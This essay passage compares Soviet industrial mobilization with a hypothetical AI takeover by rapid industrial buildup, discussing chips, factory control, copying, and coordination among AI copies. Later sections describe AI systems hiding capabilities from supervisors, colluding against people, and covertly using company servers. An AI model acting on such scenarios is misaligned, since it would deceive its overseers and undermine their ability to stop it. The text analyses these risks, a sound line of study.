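The comparison with the Soviet Union fails in one important way, because no one inside the country could stop the state from building factories. An AI buildup would need power plants, mines and robots, but people could see these and might interrupt the work. In *AI 2027*, people let the buildup continue because they believe the AI serves them. People could also mobilize with the same machines if they had AI systems on their side. The AI's mobilization would therefore have to last only until people could no longer reverse it, but they would have to tolerate it until then.

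The most useful evidence would be how quickly robot production and electricity supply double. Epoch AI found that mature kinds of robots have doubled in 10 to 16 months. If whole supply chains began to grow at that rate, a takeover by mobilization would look much more plausible. If they took five years or more to double, people would have more time to respond, and an AI system would probably need a technological advantage to take over.

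### Who controls the factories

The Soviet state owned nearly all its factories and could order them to produce tanks instead of tractors. AI systems would depend on chips, power stations and factories that belong to people. Karnofsky expects people to close most of this gap themselves by putting AI to work throughout the economy, because doing so is profitable. Binder similarly argues that bans on automated industry would fail. A state or country that allowed it would become vastly richer than its neighbors, so "Someone would say yes." These are reasons to expect people to build the machines, but they don't show that people would lose the ability to turn them off.

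The Soviet record suggests that owning factories gives less control than it appears to. Managers hid capacity, and the leadership let consumption rise partly to keep people working hard. Machines need electricity and spare parts but no consumer goods. In Binder's model, if consumption stays at today's level and machines run around the clock, investment passes 60 percent of output by the second year and approaches 90 percent by the fourth. The Soviet investment share never got much above a third. Binder doubts any real economy would hold consumption down for that long, and finds that investing more than about 70 percent of output would not speed up growth, because the industries that make machines can expand only so fast.

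A reader of *Part 1* asked why an economy would keep doubling if people did not want that many more goods. The Soviet case partly answers this. Consumption fell as a share of output for half a century while the state built steelworks and weapons, so an economy can grow to serve the purposes of whoever controls it. Binder worries that full automation could make every state resemble one that lives on oil income, whose rulers can ignore their citizens because they don't need them as taxpayers or soldiers. This would be dangerous even if the AI systems obeyed their owners.

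People could probably withhold chips more easily than any other input, because so few factories make the advanced ones. A reader of *Part 1* thought that doubling the production of cutting-edge chips could be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could spend more on them to make up for long lead times, though he had not studied the industry in detail. Soviet planners could also spend more on a missing part, but production still stopped until it arrived. Older kinds of chips would be easier to produce in large numbers, which could ease the bottleneck if AI workers could run on them.

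If automated industry could repair and supply itself after people stopped cooperating, that would be strong evidence that mobilization could succeed. As long as robots depend on chips, fuel and repairs that people control, an AI system would need either human help or an invention that removed the dependence.

### How far copying can go

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey applies the Soviet experience to AI, though he writes about innovation, not takeover. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), he argues that centralized bureaucracies are good at using existing technology, while new technology comes from many people trying different things. Khrushchev's government tried to build a Soviet counterpart to Silicon Valley in Zelenograd, on the edge of Moscow. Zelenograd had plenty of scientific talent, but officials in Moscow directed the work, and the country failed to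 benefit much from computing.

An imitator can even overtake the inventor for a while. Frey reports that Japanese car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones by 1980, and that about two-thirds of Japanese research went into improving production processes. Japan improved Western products such as color televisions, then lost ground when software became more important than hardware.

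This helps the case for mobilization. AI systems learn from much of what people have written down, so they start with far more borrowed knowledge than the Soviet Union had in 1928, and Binder's calculations use only American production methods from 2017. East German industry could make little use of stolen designs where its engineers and equipment were weak. AI workers with expert skills would have less of this problem. But copying alone would give AI systems the same weapons and factories as people, so they would still need greater numbers or better organization to win.

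The Soviet record also shows that an advantage from invention can be short-lived. The United States had a nuclear monopoly only from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union. The Soviet bomb project had top priority and help from espionage. An invention could decide an AI takeover only if the AI system used it before others could copy it or was too far ahead for them to catch up. Bostrom's argument assumes a gap in ability much larger than the one between American and Soviet physicists, so the nuclear case is weak evidence against it.

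Frey doubts that current AI methods will soon invent much. He argues that language models repeat the consensus in their training data, so one trained in 1633 would have placed the Earth at the center of the universe. As Binder notes, AI systems now produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, which makes Frey's argument hard to maintain. However, mathematics is a special case, as it was in the Soviet Union.

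Better evidence would be an AI-designed industrial process that clearly outperformed the best human-designed one in regular production. A steady supply of these would suggest that research ability matters most. If AI-run factories mostly matched the best existing plants at lower cost, mobilization would look more important.

### Whether AI copies would behave like Soviet enterprises

Soviet planning suffered because managers had different goals than the planners and hid what they knew. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, expects AI to remove most of this problem. Copies of one AI system would have the same or very similar values, so they could ask each other for information and get an honest answer. A commenter on the post quotes a similar passage from Bostrom, who thought an AI system with perfectly loyal parts could grow while avoiding many of the inefficiencies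 of human organizations.

In the pump factory example, an AI manager that shared the planner's goals would install the new process and report all 13,200 pumps, because it would have no bonus to lose and no reason to fear a higher target. If Dai is right, the ratchet effect and the hoarding that went with it would largely disappear, and central planning might work much better for AI copies than it did for people.

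Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that communication would still take considerable time and effort. In his experience, large companies often struggled because their plans were too large and complex for any employee to understand, even one who wanted to follow them. Dai suggested running each division like a separate company, with a central manager looking for chances to coordinate. Shah pointed out that the divisions might then no longer compete with other firms, so nobody could tell which were doing badly. Dai thought separate accounts would solve this, but Soviet enterprises had those too, and the state still covered their losses. Copies with shared values might be more willing to close a failing division, but they would still need a way to identify one.

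Frey makes a related point by citing the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought the main difficulty of planning was gathering local knowledge, not processing data. Soviet planners had no benchmarks for judging a factory when technology was changing. The Polish economist Oskar Lange thought computers could replace the market, and Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* recalls that Soviet planners had similar hopes for them. Parson (2020), in *Max*, asks whether AI could now do the gathering, analysis and control that human planners could not. The AI in *AI 2027* gets around part of the problem by directing construction workers in every detail through phones and augmented-reality glasses, which also let it see what they see. The workers would still have their own interests, and Davidson and Hadshar expect the first stage of an industrial explosion to depend on such workers.

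Dai mentions the Soviet economy for a different reason. When planning seemed like it might outperform markets, many people in the West wanted to adopt it, and Dai expects similar pressure if one country lets a single AI run its economy. He adds that the episode is also a reason to be wary of predicting the future from theory, as he was doing.

AI systems might not share goals. Only copies of the same model have an obvious reason to, and even their goals could diverge if they learned from different work. In *AI 2027*, one generation of AI tries to pass its makers' values on to the next and fails, and the American and Chinese systems have to bargain before they cooperate against people. Karnofsky's argument that many competing AIs would not protect humanity also depends on AIs cooperating with each other. If they did not, people might be able to use some AI systems against others, and a takeover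 would resemble the rivalry between Soviet ministries more than the work of a single planner.

Shared goals might also make invention harder. If Frey is right that breakthroughs come from many independent attempts, a million copies of one model may explore fewer ideas than a million different researchers, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. This would hinder mobilization less, since building more factories of a known design does not require new ideas.

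The Soviet incentive problem could reappear between AI systems and their human supervisors. An AI system whose goals differed from its company's would have the same reason as the pump manager to hide what it could do. Karnofsky imagines AIs that appear to work on their company's projects while using its servers for their own purposes.

Experiments could test some of this. If very large teams of identical copies kept producing more as they grew, and reported their failures to each other accurately, that would support Dai's view and the case that numbers are enough. If the extra copies mostly duplicated each other's work, or lost track of the overall plan as Shah expects, an AI system would need better ideas more than it needed more workers.
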